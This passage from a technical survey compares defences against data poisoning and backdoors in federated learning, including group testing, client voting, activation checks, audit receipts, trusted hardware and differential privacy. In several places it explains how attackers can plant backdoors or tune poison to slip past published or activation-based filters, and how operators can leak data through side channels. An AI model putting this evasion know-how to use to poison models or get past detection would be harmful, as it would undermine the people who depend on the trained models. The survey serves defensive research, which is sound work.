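Such a proof would still make some attacks harder, because attackers could only poison their data. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction test, data poisoning required 50 times as many clients as sending arbitrary updates.

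To rule out poisoned data as well, someone would have to vouch for the examples. Liu and colleagues do this with watermarks, embedding in each image a code that depends on a secret key and on the time and place of recording. The code shows that someone with the key vouched for the time and place, but the researchers note that it doesn't certify that the image is genuine. A malicious client with a valid key could still watermark a misleading picture, and the code doesn't verify the label.

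### Proofs by the aggregator

All these systems make clients prove something to the server. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) instead has the aggregator receive every update in plaintext, filter out suspicious ones, and prove to clients or outside auditors that it followed the published rule. This protects against an aggregator that drops a competitor's updates or reports a false average, but it doesn't hide anything from the aggregator.

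Clients rescale their updates to a standard length and publish a commitment to every entry. The aggregator adds up the rescaled updates to get a reference w̄, then keeps each update w_i whose cosine similarity with w̄ is at least a threshold τ. Divisions and square roots are awkward to prove, so it proves an equivalent condition instead:

⟨w̄, w_i⟩² ≥ τ² ‖w̄‖² ‖w_i‖² and ⟨w̄, w_i⟩ ≥ 0

If w̄ is (3, 4), w_i is (1, 0) and τ is 0.5, the left side is 9 and the right side is 6.25, so the update passes. The second condition is needed because (−1, 0) points the wrong way but also gives 9 after squaring.

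The aggregator commits to a hidden 1 for each update it keeps and a hidden 0 for each one it rejects, then proves that it used these numbers in the average. Auditors don't learn whose updates were rejected or how many. Attackers also don't get feedback that would help them find the threshold.

Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the filter on three datasets with 10% to 40% of clients malicious. Accuracy averaged 2.7 percentage points below its level without an attack, compared with 2.8 points for the median and 4.1 for Krum. An earlier filter by some of the same researchers lost 1.8 points, but its steps are impractical to prove. The tests covered label flipping and five attacks meant to reduce overall accuracy, so they don't show how well the filter handles backdoors.

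The researchers timed a prototype on smaller examples and estimated how long the main proofs would take at larger sizes:

| Parameters | Clients | Producing the proof | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 1.8 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 1 million | 100 | 2.5 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 6 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

These figures assume that the aggregator doesn't help a malicious client get past the check on rescaled lengths. Without that assumption, each client would have to prove that it rescaled its update properly, which would add about 28 minutes of checking in the largest case. Storage could also be a problem, because with a commitment for every entry, 1,000 clients and a million parameters would produce a billion commitments per round, or roughly 30 gigabytes.

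An aggregator that sees the updates can compare clients, which a client cannot do in its own proof. Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately did not hide updates from the aggregator because they considered that too much for one paper. They expect some of their techniques to carry over to hidden updates, since a filter on hidden data also has to make comparisons without revealing the results.

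## Can defenders inspect groups of clients or the finished model instead?

Secure aggregation hides each client's update, but the server still chooses which updates to add together and sees the resulting model. It can add up the updates from several small groups separately and compare the groups' averages, or it can accept the total from all clients and have someone test the new model.

### Comparing the averages of small groups

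*Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo, 2021) describes a system called SHARE that compares groups of clients. In each round, the server randomly divides the clients into groups of equal size. Clients in each group mask their updates so that the server can recover only the group's average. The server then applies a robust rule, such as the trimmed mean or Krum, to these averages, treating each one as a single client's update.

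Suppose honest clients send 1.0 and one attacker sends −9. The average is −1.0 in a group of five, which stands out from the other groups' 1.0, but 0 in a group of 10. Averaging over a group of size m shrinks the attacker's deviation by a factor of m, but shrinks the normal variation between honest groups by only √m, so an attacker is harder to spot in a larger group.

Larger groups also let each attacker spoil more honest work. The chance that a random group contains no attacker is

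P(clean) = C(n − f, m) / C(n, m)

where n is the number of clients, f is the number of attackers, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b clients from a. The table gives the averages for 100 clients, 5 of them malicious.

| Group size | Groups | Clean groups | Honest clients in spoiled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 45.1 | 5 |
| 5 | 20 | 15.4 | 18 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.8 | 37 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.6 | 63 |

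The median and Krum need most of their inputs to be clean. With groups of five, the attackers can spoil at most 5 of the 20 groups, so there is always a clean majority. With groups of 10, an average of 5.8 of the 10 groups are clean, but in about a third of rounds the attackers land in five different groups and spoil half of them, which leaves no clean majority. In the worst case, according to Velicheti and colleagues, a robust rule that tolerates q attackers when applied to individual updates tolerates only q/m when applied to groups of size m.

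In a test of SHARE with 60 clients, 12 trained on CIFAR-10 images with flipped labels. Krum and the trimmed mean, set to discard two thirds of its inputs, both worked with groups of three, but accuracy fell as the groups grew, until training failed. This is probably because fewer of the larger groups are clean. By the formula, an average of 10.1 of the 20 groups of three are clean, but only 2.5 of the 10 groups of six.

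A rule called Zeno++ worked at every group size in the test because it doesn't compare the groups with each other. The server computes a gradient ∇f_s on its own validation data and scores each group's update g:

score = −η ⟨∇f_s, g⟩ − ρ ‖g‖²

The first term of the score estimates how much the update would reduce the loss on the server's validation data, and the second penalises large updates. The server keeps any group whose score is high enough, so the method can work even when most groups are corrupted. But the validation data in these experiments was a balanced sample of 5% of the clients' training data, which a server in a private system shouldn't have.

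Smaller groups hide each client less. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues recovered most of the training sentences from an average of four clients' updates, so groups of five would be risky for hospitals fine-tuning a language model.

SHARE can also leak more than the group size suggests. To recover honest updates lost in spoiled groups, the server can regroup the same updates several times in one round and average the results. Suppose four clients work in pairs, and the first three hold 4, 7 and 2. After three regroupings, the server has seen every pair, including the sums 4 + 7 = 11, 4 + 2 = 6 and 7 + 2 = 9. It can then calculate

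(11 + 6 − 9) / 2 = 4

which is the first client's value. Velicheti and colleagues acknowledge that the risk grows with each regrouping. Even so, their default was 10 regroupings, and with 60 clients in groups of three this gives the server 200 averages of 60 unknown updates. That is almost certainly enough to solve for all of them. They found that a single grouping often worked well, which avoids the problem, but when each client had images from only two classes, the median and Krum did better with more regroupings.

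### Using overlapping groups to find the culprit

SHARE can discard a poisoned group but can't identify the attacker in it, so the same attacker can return in the next round. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) identifies attackers with group testing, a method doctors use to find a few infected people by testing pooled samples.

Nine clients can be arranged in a square, numbered 1 to 9 from left to right and top to bottom, with each row and each column forming a group of three. If client 5 is malicious, the middle row and the middle column fail the test, and client 5 is the only client in both. If clients 1 and 5 are both malicious, two rows and two columns fail. Clients 2 and 4 are then also in two failing groups each, so the test results don't distinguish them from the attackers.

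FedGT uses a more efficient arrangement from the theory of error-correcting codes, with 15 clients in 8 overlapping groups of 4. The server tests each group's average model on 100 clean examples. It clusters the groups by their accuracy and by the main direction in which the last layer's weights vary, then passes the groups in the most accurate cluster. Because a test can be wrong, the server calculates how likely each client is to be malicious, rather than just looking for clients whose groups all failed. It assumes that each test has a 5% chance of error and excludes the most suspicious clients from the rest of the training.

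Overlapping groups can weaken privacy because the server can combine their sums. If it had the sums of clients 1, 2 and 3 and of clients 1, 2 and 4, it could subtract one from the other to get the difference between the updates of clients 3 and 4. In the nine-client square, no combination of row and column sums leaves fewer than three clients. Xhemrishi and colleagues proved that the smallest number of clients left in any such combination determines the privacy. For their arrangement this number is four, so each client has the same privacy as in a secure sum of four clients.

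In one test, malicious clients labelled pictures of horses as deer. The table shows the percentage of horse pictures that the final model classified as deer. RFA is an earlier method that approximates a kind of median through repeated secure sums. The last column shows the result if the server can identify the malicious clients and removes them from the start.

| Malicious clients (of 15) | No defence | RFA | FedGT | Attackers known |
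|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 17.6 | 11.1 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 38.4 | 25.2 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

FedGT nearly matched a server that knew which clients were attackers, but it also removed honest clients. With five attackers, its overall accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 80.5% for that server. Removing honest clients did more harm on a medical dataset in which clients had different kinds of skin images and the attackers labelled melanomas as moles. FedGT reduced the share of melanomas that the model mistook for moles from 38.7% to 17.7%, but accuracy averaged over the classes fell from 60.3% to 54.9%. A version that flags only as many clients as the estimated number of attackers did better there, reducing the share of mistaken melanomas to 22.7% and raising average accuracy to 61.4%.

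The server ran the group tests only once, in the first or fifth round. That round took about twice as much communication as a normal secure sum, whereas RFA takes three times as much in every round. However, damage from earlier rounds is already in the model, and a client that behaved well during the test could attack afterwards. The server can repeat the test, but this requires more communication. The experiments covered only mislabelled data, which lowers accuracy on clean validation images. A backdoor with a hidden trigger might leave that accuracy unchanged, so it would need a different test.

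*DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) uses overlapping groups of clients and two servers. Each client sends its update plus random noise to one server and its update minus the same noise to the other, so the average of the two versions is the real update. The servers calculate each group's average update and its distance from the average of all the clients. A client's score is the sum of its groups' distances. The servers keep the clients with scores closest to the median and take credits away from the rest, which must leave when their credits run out.

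With 20% of clients malicious and non-IID data, DSFL reached 61.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, compared with 28.1% for plain averaging. A round with 10 clients took 56 milliseconds and about 1.1 megabytes, roughly twice as much as plain averaging. A scheme with homomorphic encryption took 1 second and 13 megabytes. The accuracy figures deserve some caution, because plain averaging scored only 9.4% on the same dataset with half as many attackers.

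The scoring has a weakness, because it adds up more distances for a client in more groups. In Herath and colleagues' example, one client belongs to four groups and another to two, so their scores would differ even if both were honest. Averaging each client's distances instead of summing them would fix this.

Privacy is a bigger problem, because two of the groups in that example share two of their three members. The server that receives the group sums can subtract one from the other to learn the difference between the remaining two clients' updates. If either of those clients colludes with the server, the server can work out the other's update. Herath and colleagues designed DSFL after finding that one colluding client could expose everyone in an earlier two-server scheme, LSFL, but their example doesn't fully remove that danger. Their security proofs also still assume that the servers don't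 collude, although they present DSFL as avoiding this assumption, which LSFL makes.

### Asking clients to test the new model

The server can leave secure aggregation unchanged and look for signs of poisoning in the new global model. Clients can help with this, since they have plenty of data to test the model on and the server may have little. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), a random set of clients tests each new model on their private data and votes on whether to keep it. If enough of them object, the server returns to the previous model.

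Each client compares the new model's errors on each class with those of recent models. Clients can't test for the backdoor directly because they don't know the trigger, but planting a backdoor often changes the errors on one or two classes, even when overall accuracy stays the same. If the last few models misclassified about 8% of a client's bird pictures and the new one misclassifies 15%, the client might vote to reject it.

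An attacker can adjust its update until this side effect disappears on its own data, but it can't test the update on other clients' data. Andreina and colleagues argue that the variety of the clients' data, which hampers most robust rules, helps here. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten characters, using the backdoor attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. None of the voting clients had examples of the backdoor. The vote detected up to 100% of poisoned rounds and wrongly rejected fewer than 5% of clean ones. Detection remained high when the attacker adapted to the defence.

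Malicious clients can also vote to approve a poisoned model or reject a clean one, so the method assumes that most clients in each round are honest. If a backdoor affects a disease that only one hospital treats, an honest majority may still outvote that hospital, as with SafeNet's vote.

The vote also can't identify the attacker. When the clients reject a round, the server loses the honest clients' updates too, and an attacker who takes part often could stop training. *CrowdGuard* (2022) instead has clients test one another's individual models, which can identify an attacker, but it relies on protected hardware to keep those models private.

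The loss reports that Bhaskar and colleagues use take less work than a vote but are easier to fake. The server calculates how much each client's reported loss changes between rounds:

Δ_i = |ℓ_i,t − ℓ_i,t−1| / (ℓ_i,t−1 + ε)

where ℓ_i,t is client i's loss in round t and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A fall from 0.80 to 0.72 gives 0.1, while a jump to 1.60 gives 1.0. The server flags very large changes, and very small ones unless the loss is already low. It then reduces the client's weight for several rounds, so the client can't escape by alternating between good and bad behaviour.

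A poisoner can report 0.72, whereas a dishonest client in BaFFLe controls only one vote among many. Bhaskar and colleagues leave combining their method with secure aggregation to future work.

### Catching the trigger when someone uses the model

A defender can also inspect the model after training. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning*, Mastour, Haidar and colleagues (2026) accept all the encrypted updates unfiltered and examine the finished model's internal activations each time it makes a prediction.

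Their method looks for dormant neurons, which hardly respond to ordinary inputs but become very active when the trigger is present. The defender runs a small clean dataset through the model, records the normal activations for each class and sets a threshold for each. For example, if certain neurons stay below 0.3 on clean pictures of birds but reach 4 on a picture that the model labels as a bird, the defender rejects that prediction.

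In the experiments, the backdoor worked 99% of the time and the model was 90% accurate on its main task. The defence detected all the poisoned images. It doesn't lengthen training, and because it doesn't compare clients, it avoids the errors that differences between clients cause in Krum. But its usefulness also depends on how many clean images it rejects, since a low enough threshold would reject every poisoned image along with many clean ones.

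To run this check, the defender needs clean examples of every class and has to see the model's activations unencrypted. In a system such as SABLE, where the clients hold the key, the clients would have to run it. A customer who can only send inputs to a company's model and receive answers couldn't run it.

An attacker who knows about the check could train the backdoor to use neurons that are also active on ordinary inputs, much as Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a model to evade a detector. Triggers that don't add a patch to the image may also be harder to catch. For example, a network already needs neurons that respond to green paint and to cars, so a backdoor triggered by green cars might not activate any neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs.

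Testing a finished model is harder still when its behaviour changes without a trigger. Draganov and colleagues measured the effect of Phantom Transfer by asking a model for its favourites, but they knew which answers to look for.

### Tracing a bad prediction to its source

When several owners train a model on secret-shared data, an investigation may begin months later, after someone notices a harmful prediction. A malicious owner could then give investigators a clean dataset instead of the one it used. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system that prevents this swap without revealing the data.

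Before training, each owner publishes a short commitment to its dataset. The servers then train the model inside MPC and commit to the result. They issue a receipt that contains all the commitments, with signatures from the servers and the owners. When a customer uses the model, the servers extend the receipt to cover the input and the prediction. The customer keeps this 720-byte receipt and can later use it to demand an audit.

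At the audit, the owners secret-share their datasets again, and the servers have to check them against the commitments. Recomputing a commitment inside MPC would take a long time, so Arc treats the numbers in a dataset as the coefficients of a polynomial:

g(β) = x_1 β + x_2 β² + … + x_d β^d

The servers choose a random β only after the owner has shared its data. They calculate g(β) on the shares, which takes only additions and multiplications by public numbers, and the owner proves that the polynomial it committed to has the same value at β. If the original data are (3, 1, 4) and β is 2, the value is 6 + 4 + 32 = 42. An owner that substitutes (3, 1, 5) gets 50 and fails the check. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so a swap almost certainly fails if β is chosen from a large enough range. The owner also adds a random mask to the value so that it reveals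 nothing about the data.

The servers can then trace the prediction in two ways. One estimates the influence of individual training examples by finding those with the most similar internal representations. The other makes the model partly forget each owner's data in turn and checks whether the suspicious prediction weakens or disappears. This identifies an owner but reveals less about individual records. If an owner submits different data or disrupts the calculation, the audit identifies that owner as at fault.

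The table shows how much time the commitments add to private training on three servers that follow the protocol and share a fast local network. It compares Arc with hashing the data inside MPC and with making a separate commitment to every number.

| Model | Private training | Added by Arc | Added by hashing | Added by separate commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income prediction, 3,000 parameters | 2 minutes | 5 seconds | 9 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
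| Handwritten digits, 431,000 parameters | 2 hours | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours | 22 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 3.9 million parameters | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
| BERT language model, 85 million parameters | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

Arc adds less than 0.5% to the training time for the two largest models. Its commitments make each private prediction take at least ten times longer, but add only a few seconds to a few minutes. The audit is another MPC calculation on the original data, so every owner has to keep its dataset and remain available to take part.

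A commitment proves that an owner hasn't changed its data, but doesn't show that the data were clean. Arc therefore can't stop poison from entering the model, and an investigation can't start until a customer recognises a bad prediction and still has the receipt. The threat of being named might deter a bank with a reputation to protect. It would be less of a deterrent to someone who has secretly broken into the bank's systems, because the audit would name the bank.

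### Repairing the model

Finding the attacker doesn't remove a backdoor already in the model. In the FedGT experiments with images of horses and melanomas, the attack succeeded far less often after the server excluded the suspected clients, because the remaining clients kept training the model on correctly labelled examples. Backdoors that affect rare inputs may last much longer.

If the clients in BaFFLe detect a poisoned round, the server returns to the previous model and no repair is needed. If they miss one, the poisoned model joins the history they use to judge later models, and the backdoor starts to look normal. The method of Mastour and colleagues leaves the backdoor in the model and blocks its effects one prediction at a time, so anyone who copies the model without the check also gets a working backdoor.

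After an audit with Arc, the owners could retrain without the culprit's data, which would take about another 15 hours for the CIFAR-10 model and more than five days for BERT. The partial forgetting used in the audit is quicker, but it only has to change one suspicious prediction, so it may leave the backdoor working on other inputs. In SafeNet, each owner trains a separate model, so the others can remove the culprit's model from the vote without retraining.

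## Can protected hardware do the inspection?

Testing groups of clients or finished models works around the server's inability to read individual updates. A program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) can read those updates because it works on decrypted data. It can apply the median, Krum or a data filter, while the company that operates the machine sees only the output.

### How a client comes to trust a program

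The processor first has to isolate the program. AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts each virtual machine's data with a separate key before the data reach the memory chips. *SNPGuard* (2024) explains that the hardware also stops the hypervisor, the software that manages a server's virtual machines, from writing to that memory. Intel's SGX isolates a smaller area called an enclave, which holds only the sensitive part of an application.

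Clients then need evidence of which program is inside, and remote attestation provides it. According to *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), the processor issues a report that typically contains a hash of the running code, some further data and a signature. In AMD's chips, the signing key derives from secrets stored in the chip's fuses, and the manufacturer vouches for it. A typical exchange runs as follows:

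1. The program creates a key pair inside the TEE and includes a hash of the public key in its report.
2. The client checks the signature and compares the code hash with that of the program it expects.
3. The client encrypts its update so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it.
4. The program decrypts the update inside the TEE, runs the defence and releases the result.

If the report did not include the public key, the operator could pass on a genuine report alongside a key of its own and read everything the client sent.

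A client may also upload data for a program that will run days later. In that case, a separate key service holds the decryption key and releases it only to a program whose report matches the rules attached to the data.

A robust rule runs at ordinary speed inside the TEE because it works on plain numbers. One core can make 45 million such comparisons in about a second, whereas SABLE needed almost four minutes on 64 cores to make the same number on ciphertexts.

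### Robust aggregation in an enclave

*SEAR* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) puts a robust aggregation rule inside an SGX enclave. Clients attest the enclave and send it their encrypted models. The main difficulty was the small amount of protected memory. A hundred updates with a million parameters each take about 400 megabytes, more than the enclaves of the time could comfortably hold. SEAR therefore has two ways of storing the updates, to suit different aggregation algorithms, and looks for Byzantine clients by sampling. On a local network, it was four to six times faster than an earlier secure aggregation system without protection against Byzantine clients.

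SEAR relies on one server, which *Voltran* (2024) criticises as a single point of failure. The server's operator can't read or alter the program but controls the network connection and the storage. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *DIST-FL* that the operator can use this control to extract individual updates.

Suppose the enclave adds the updates 4, 7 and 2 and releases 13. The operator restores the enclave's saved state from before the sum, withholds the first client's message and runs the round again. The second result is 9, so the first client must have sent 4.

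Krum makes the attack easier because it outputs one client's whole update. The operator repeats the round, leaving out a different client each time, until the output changes. The change indicates that the original output was the missing client's update. The operator then excludes that client permanently and repeats the process to obtain the next update.

The operator can also choose clients to its advantage. In one simulation, it excluded the 25 of 100 clients that had pictures of trucks, and the resulting model was bad at recognising trucks. If the operator filled a round with malicious clients, Krum would be comparing updates from a group without an honest majority, so the enclave would run the computation correctly and still produce a poisoned result.

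DIST-FL spreads the work over several servers, each with its own TEE. They keep a shared record that they can add to but not rewrite, so one operator can't return to an earlier state unnoticed. Before aggregating, the leading server must collect reports from at least f + 1 servers of which updates they received, where f is the number of servers that might be malicious. At least one report therefore comes from an honest server, which makes it hard for the leader to drop a client without being noticed. The servers record only the encrypted result of each aggregation, since copying every update between them would be slow. In tests with 50 SGX machines in three data centres and up to 3,400 clients, performance matched that of a single TEE.

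### Checking the code that clients run

A TEE on the server protects the updates from the operator, but a client can still send any vector. OpenFL, an open-source library that Foley, Sheller and colleagues developed for groups such as hospitals (*OpenFL*, 2022), can run the clients' training code in SGX enclaves too. All participants agree on the training plan and code in advance. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the server's TEE can then check which code ran on each client before accepting the update.

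Attested training in a trusted execution environment (TEE) gives much the same assurance as a zero-knowledge proof of training but takes far less computation, since recent TEEs run at close to normal speed, according to Foley and colleagues. A group of 71 clinical sites has used OpenFL to train a model that outlines brain tumours. However, Foley and colleagues report no measurements of how well attestation protects against poisoning.

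Many small devices can't fit their training into a TEE. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, designed Sentinel for such devices. The training runs outside the TEE, and a small recorder inside it logs the program's jumps and function calls and how it uses the data, weights, gradients and loss. At the end of the round, the recorder signs

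H(control flow, variables, update, challenge)

where H is a hash function and the challenge is a fresh number from the server that prevents a client from reusing an old report. The server accepts the update only if the log matches a correct training run. In tests on Raspberry Pi computers, Sentinel added little to the running time or memory use.

Neither system compares clients with each other, so a hospital with unusual patients doesn't look suspicious. Sentinel also makes the dataset read-only once the program has loaded it, which stops malware from altering examples during training. But a client that loads poisoned data and trains on it correctly still gets a valid report, just as it could still produce a valid zero-knowledge proof of training.

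Sentinel as designed doesn't hide updates from the server, because the server needs the update to check the signature. Combining Sentinel with secure aggregation would require the recorder to sign the masked update and also attest that the masking was done correctly.

### Google's system for Gboard

Earlier systems mostly used TEEs to combine updates. In Meta's Papaya, for instance, phones compute gradients and an SGX enclave on the server aggregates them. Daly and colleagues at Google built a system that moves the training itself into TEEs. Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced it on 2 October 2026, and Google now uses it to train models for Gboard, its Android keyboard.

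Each device encrypts its training data and uploads it once. It attaches an access policy, which contains the full Python program that is allowed to process the data and the hashes of the software that will run that program. Before uploading, the device checks that the policy appears in a public log, where outsiders can read it. It makes the same check on the software of the key service, which runs in a cluster of TEEs.

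The key service later releases the decryption keys only to a TEE that matches the policy. This main TEE runs the program and can pass work to other TEEs after checking their attestation reports. Google, as the operator, receives only what the program releases, such as a model trained with differential privacy.

The system also guards against the kind of replay that DIST-FL addresses. Suppose a program publishes a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206. It can restart from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one. Otherwise, the operator could make it publish the model for round 200 again with different random noise, and two noisy versions together reveal more than a single version does.

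The table compares the new system with Google's earlier one, in which phones computed the gradients. zCDP measures the privacy budget, and a lower number means stronger protection.

| Measure | Earlier system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions to a Japanese model | 8.5 million devices in 38 days of training | 17.8 million uploads in about six days, before training began |
| Privacy budget for an English model (zCDP) | 0.641 | 0.215 |
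| Training time for the English model | 2 months | 3 weeks |

A single upload is much easier for a phone to complete. The earlier system needed the phone to be charging, on Wi-Fi and free to finish its work whenever the server formed a group, and only 24% of the available devices ever contributed to the Japanese model.

Having all the data in advance also improves privacy, because the program can space out each device's contributions. Across 5,000 rounds of training on English text, no device took part more than three times, with at least 1,822 rounds between contributions. Under the earlier system, a device could take part eight times, as few as 561 rounds apart. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed as fast with the new model as with the old one and corrected suggestions about as often.

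### What a defender could do inside it

Daly and colleagues measured privacy and usefulness but reported no test against poisoning, which they mention only when describing OpenFL. Any benefit for robustness is therefore an inference from the design.

Most importantly, clients no longer send updates. The attested program computes every gradient, so a malicious phone can't use model replacement and has to poison its data instead. The program can also limit each user's influence without a proof from the phone.

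In principle, the program could also run the defences that need raw examples. It could compare users' data and delete outliers, or it could train a model, apply spectral signatures and retrain. These methods take ordinary amounts of computation in a TEE, whereas some would take many hours under homomorphic encryption.

A defender would still have less freedom than one who owns the data. As with encrypted data, nobody could look through the rejected examples, because the program may release only results that protect privacy. The policy must also include the defence before the devices upload their data, so if researchers discovered a new attack a week later, Google could not run a new filter on the data it had already collected.

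The decryption keys also expire. With a 30-day limit and six days of collection, 24 days remain for all the training and checking. If a bad prediction led to a UTrace-style investigation several months later, there would be no data to examine.

### A filter that everyone can read

Publishing the program lets outsiders verify that it protects privacy, but it also shows attackers exactly how any filter in it works. Lesaignoux and colleagues point out that modern attacks already optimise poisoned updates to get past common defences. With the published code, an attacker could run the filter on their own machine, using public data, and adjust the poison until it passed.

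Suppose a published filter deletes any example more than 5 units from the average of its class. An attacker can place poison at an estimated distance of 4.9. To make this harder, the program could choose the threshold at random inside the TEE after all the uploads have arrived. If the threshold were equally likely to fall anywhere from 4 to 6, poison at 4.9 would pass 55% of the time, and only poison within 4 would always pass. The code would still be public and only the threshold would be secret, like an encryption method and its key. ABBR's secret random projection relies on a similar idea.

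Randomness doesn't help if no threshold separates the poison from ordinary text, which may be true of Phantom Transfer.

Daly and colleagues' system also lets the operator supply secret code or settings when the program starts, provided that the public program applies them to each user's data separately. A secret classifier could score each user's messages for signs of poisoning, much as Bendoukha and colleagues' classifier scores updates one at a time. Spectral signatures and Krum compare users with each other, so they would have to run in the public program.

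If the filter were secret, auditors couldn't tell whether it wrongly rejected people who write in a minority dialect. It could also hide code that leaks data. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated such a leak on another Google system, which lets advertisers run their own functions on protected data. A malicious function encoded the data it was processing in the pattern of memory blocks it wrote to. The operator couldn't decrypt the memory but could see which blocks changed, and read the data at 497 kilobits per second, fast enough to leak a 100-character message in less than two milliseconds. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that private processing is subject to such leaks, known as side channels.

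### What the operator can still observe

A program can leak information through side channels even if its code isn't malicious. A hypervisor can make a page of memory temporarily unavailable, so that the processor has to notify it whenever the program touches that page. This lets the hypervisor track the program's memory accesses to within 4 kilobytes, and watching the processor's cache narrows that to 64 bytes. Intel, AMD and Arm all exclude these leaks from the protections they promise for their TEEs, and leave application developers to deal with them.

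Zhang and colleagues used SNPeek, their tool for measuring such leaks, on code that Google had deployed to discover common new words for Gboard. The program counts entries from many phones and adds noise to each count. In their example, the entries are website addresses. The operator submits 99 fake entries for one site, and the target's phone reports either that site or another one. If it reports another, the program has two counts instead of one, so the loop that adds noise runs one extra time. On a simplified version of the code, a classifier trained on 1,500 recordings of each case distinguished them every time. Google's full code showed the same difference.

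Adding a random number of dummy entries, around 200 on average, hid the number of loops with little overhead. But the earlier counting stage still revealed the target through its memory use. Google's developers acknowledged the problem and said they were working on better protection.

A poisoning filter could leak in the same way if it skipped rejected data, so it would have to take the same steps for every user, as in multiparty computation. This would lose some of the speed that makes TEEs attractive, but each operation would still be much faster than on ciphertexts.

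Switching from AMD to Intel doesn't avoid the problem. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studies side channels in Intel's TDX, which Google's system supports alongside AMD's SEV-SNP. AMD plans to hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor on its newer Zen 5 chips. This would block the method the malicious function used, but page and cache leaks would remain.

### Trusting the chip maker

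Attestation depends on the keys in the chips staying secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the seed used to derive the keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with that seed could probably sign a report for the published program while running a different one that copied the data. Clients would find the signature valid and upload as usual.

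The consequences of such a failure depend on what the clients send. Under secure aggregation, the operator would still need to separate one client's gradient from the sum and reconstruct the messages from it. In Google's new system, clients send encrypted messages that the TEEs decrypt, so an operator that defeated the protection could read them directly. Key expiry would limit how much old data the operator could recover, but the key service enforces it only on a best-effort basis.

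### Training on GPUs

TEEs slow a processor down only slightly, but large models need GPUs, and few GPUs have TEEs. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, report that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips fully support TEEs. The previous generation, which includes the H100, must pass data through encrypted buffers, which slows training considerably, and older models such as the A100 have no TEE at all. Google has so far used its system for models with up to 10 million parameters, and Daly and colleagues leave GPUs to future work.

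Ge and colleagues propose a way to use older GPUs for verifiable training with differential privacy. Ordinary GPUs compute each example's gradient, limit its length and add the gradients up. A TEE on the main processor keeps the model, generates the noise and recomputes randomly chosen steps to check the GPUs' work. If it checks each step with probability p, a trainer who cheats in m steps escapes detection with probability

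(1 − p)^m

For instance, with 5% of steps checked, a trainer who cheated in 200 steps would escape detection less than 0.01% of the time, but one who cheated in 5 would escape 77% of the time. GPUs and ordinary processors round numbers slightly differently, so the TEE has to tolerate small discrepancies. It keeps a running total of these discrepancies to stop a trainer from hiding many small changes.

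For language models, this took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary training with differential privacy. Training entirely inside the main processor's TEE took 8 to 9.2 times as long. Zero-knowledge proofs can take more than 1,000 times as long, even for models with only 10 million parameters.

In Ge and colleagues' tests, cheating in fewer than 50 steps (at most 1% of the total) barely improved the model and leaked no measurable extra information about who was in the training data. The cheating trainer in these tests wanted a more accurate model than the noise allows. Ge and colleagues did not test a trainer who wanted to plant a backdoor, for which a few undetected steps might be more useful.

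The design also solves a different problem from Google's. It lets a regulator verify that a company added the promised noise, but the company's own GPUs process the training examples unencrypted, so the company can run any poisoning filter it likes. Hiding the data from the company as well would require GPUs with their own TEEs.

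## Does differential privacy help robustness or hurt it?

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much one person's data can change a model. A poisoner tries to change a model with a small amount of data, so the same limit should restrain poisoning. But DP also relies on noise, and noisy updates are harder to check for attacks. The net effect depends largely on who adds the noise and when.

### Clipping, noise and the guarantee

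A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Changing one record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1, and almost 3,000 times as likely when ε = 8, apart from the small allowance δ. A record can be a single training example or, under user-level DP, everything that one client holds. Google measures privacy loss for Gboard with zero-concentrated DP (zCDP), which uses a single number, ρ, that adds up over training steps. Training that satisfies ρ-zCDP also satisfies (ε, δ)-DP with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

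The usual way to get this guarantee is DP-SGD, which adds two operations to every training step. It first clips each contribution to a maximum length C:

clip(g) = g · min(1, C / ‖g‖)

It then adds enough Gaussian noise to hide any one clipped contribution. In the five-client example, clipping to length 1 turns the attacker's −9 into −1, and the average rises from −1.0 to 0.58.

Under central DP, clients trust the server to add noise to the aggregate. One client can move the average of n updates clipped to norm C by at most 2C/n, so a little noise is enough to hide that change. Under local DP, each client adds noise before sending its update, and the noise has to hide a change of up to 2C. Averaging n updates reduces their independent noise only by a factor of √n, so with 100 clients the average contains ten times as much noise as under central DP.

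### How quickly the guarantee weakens

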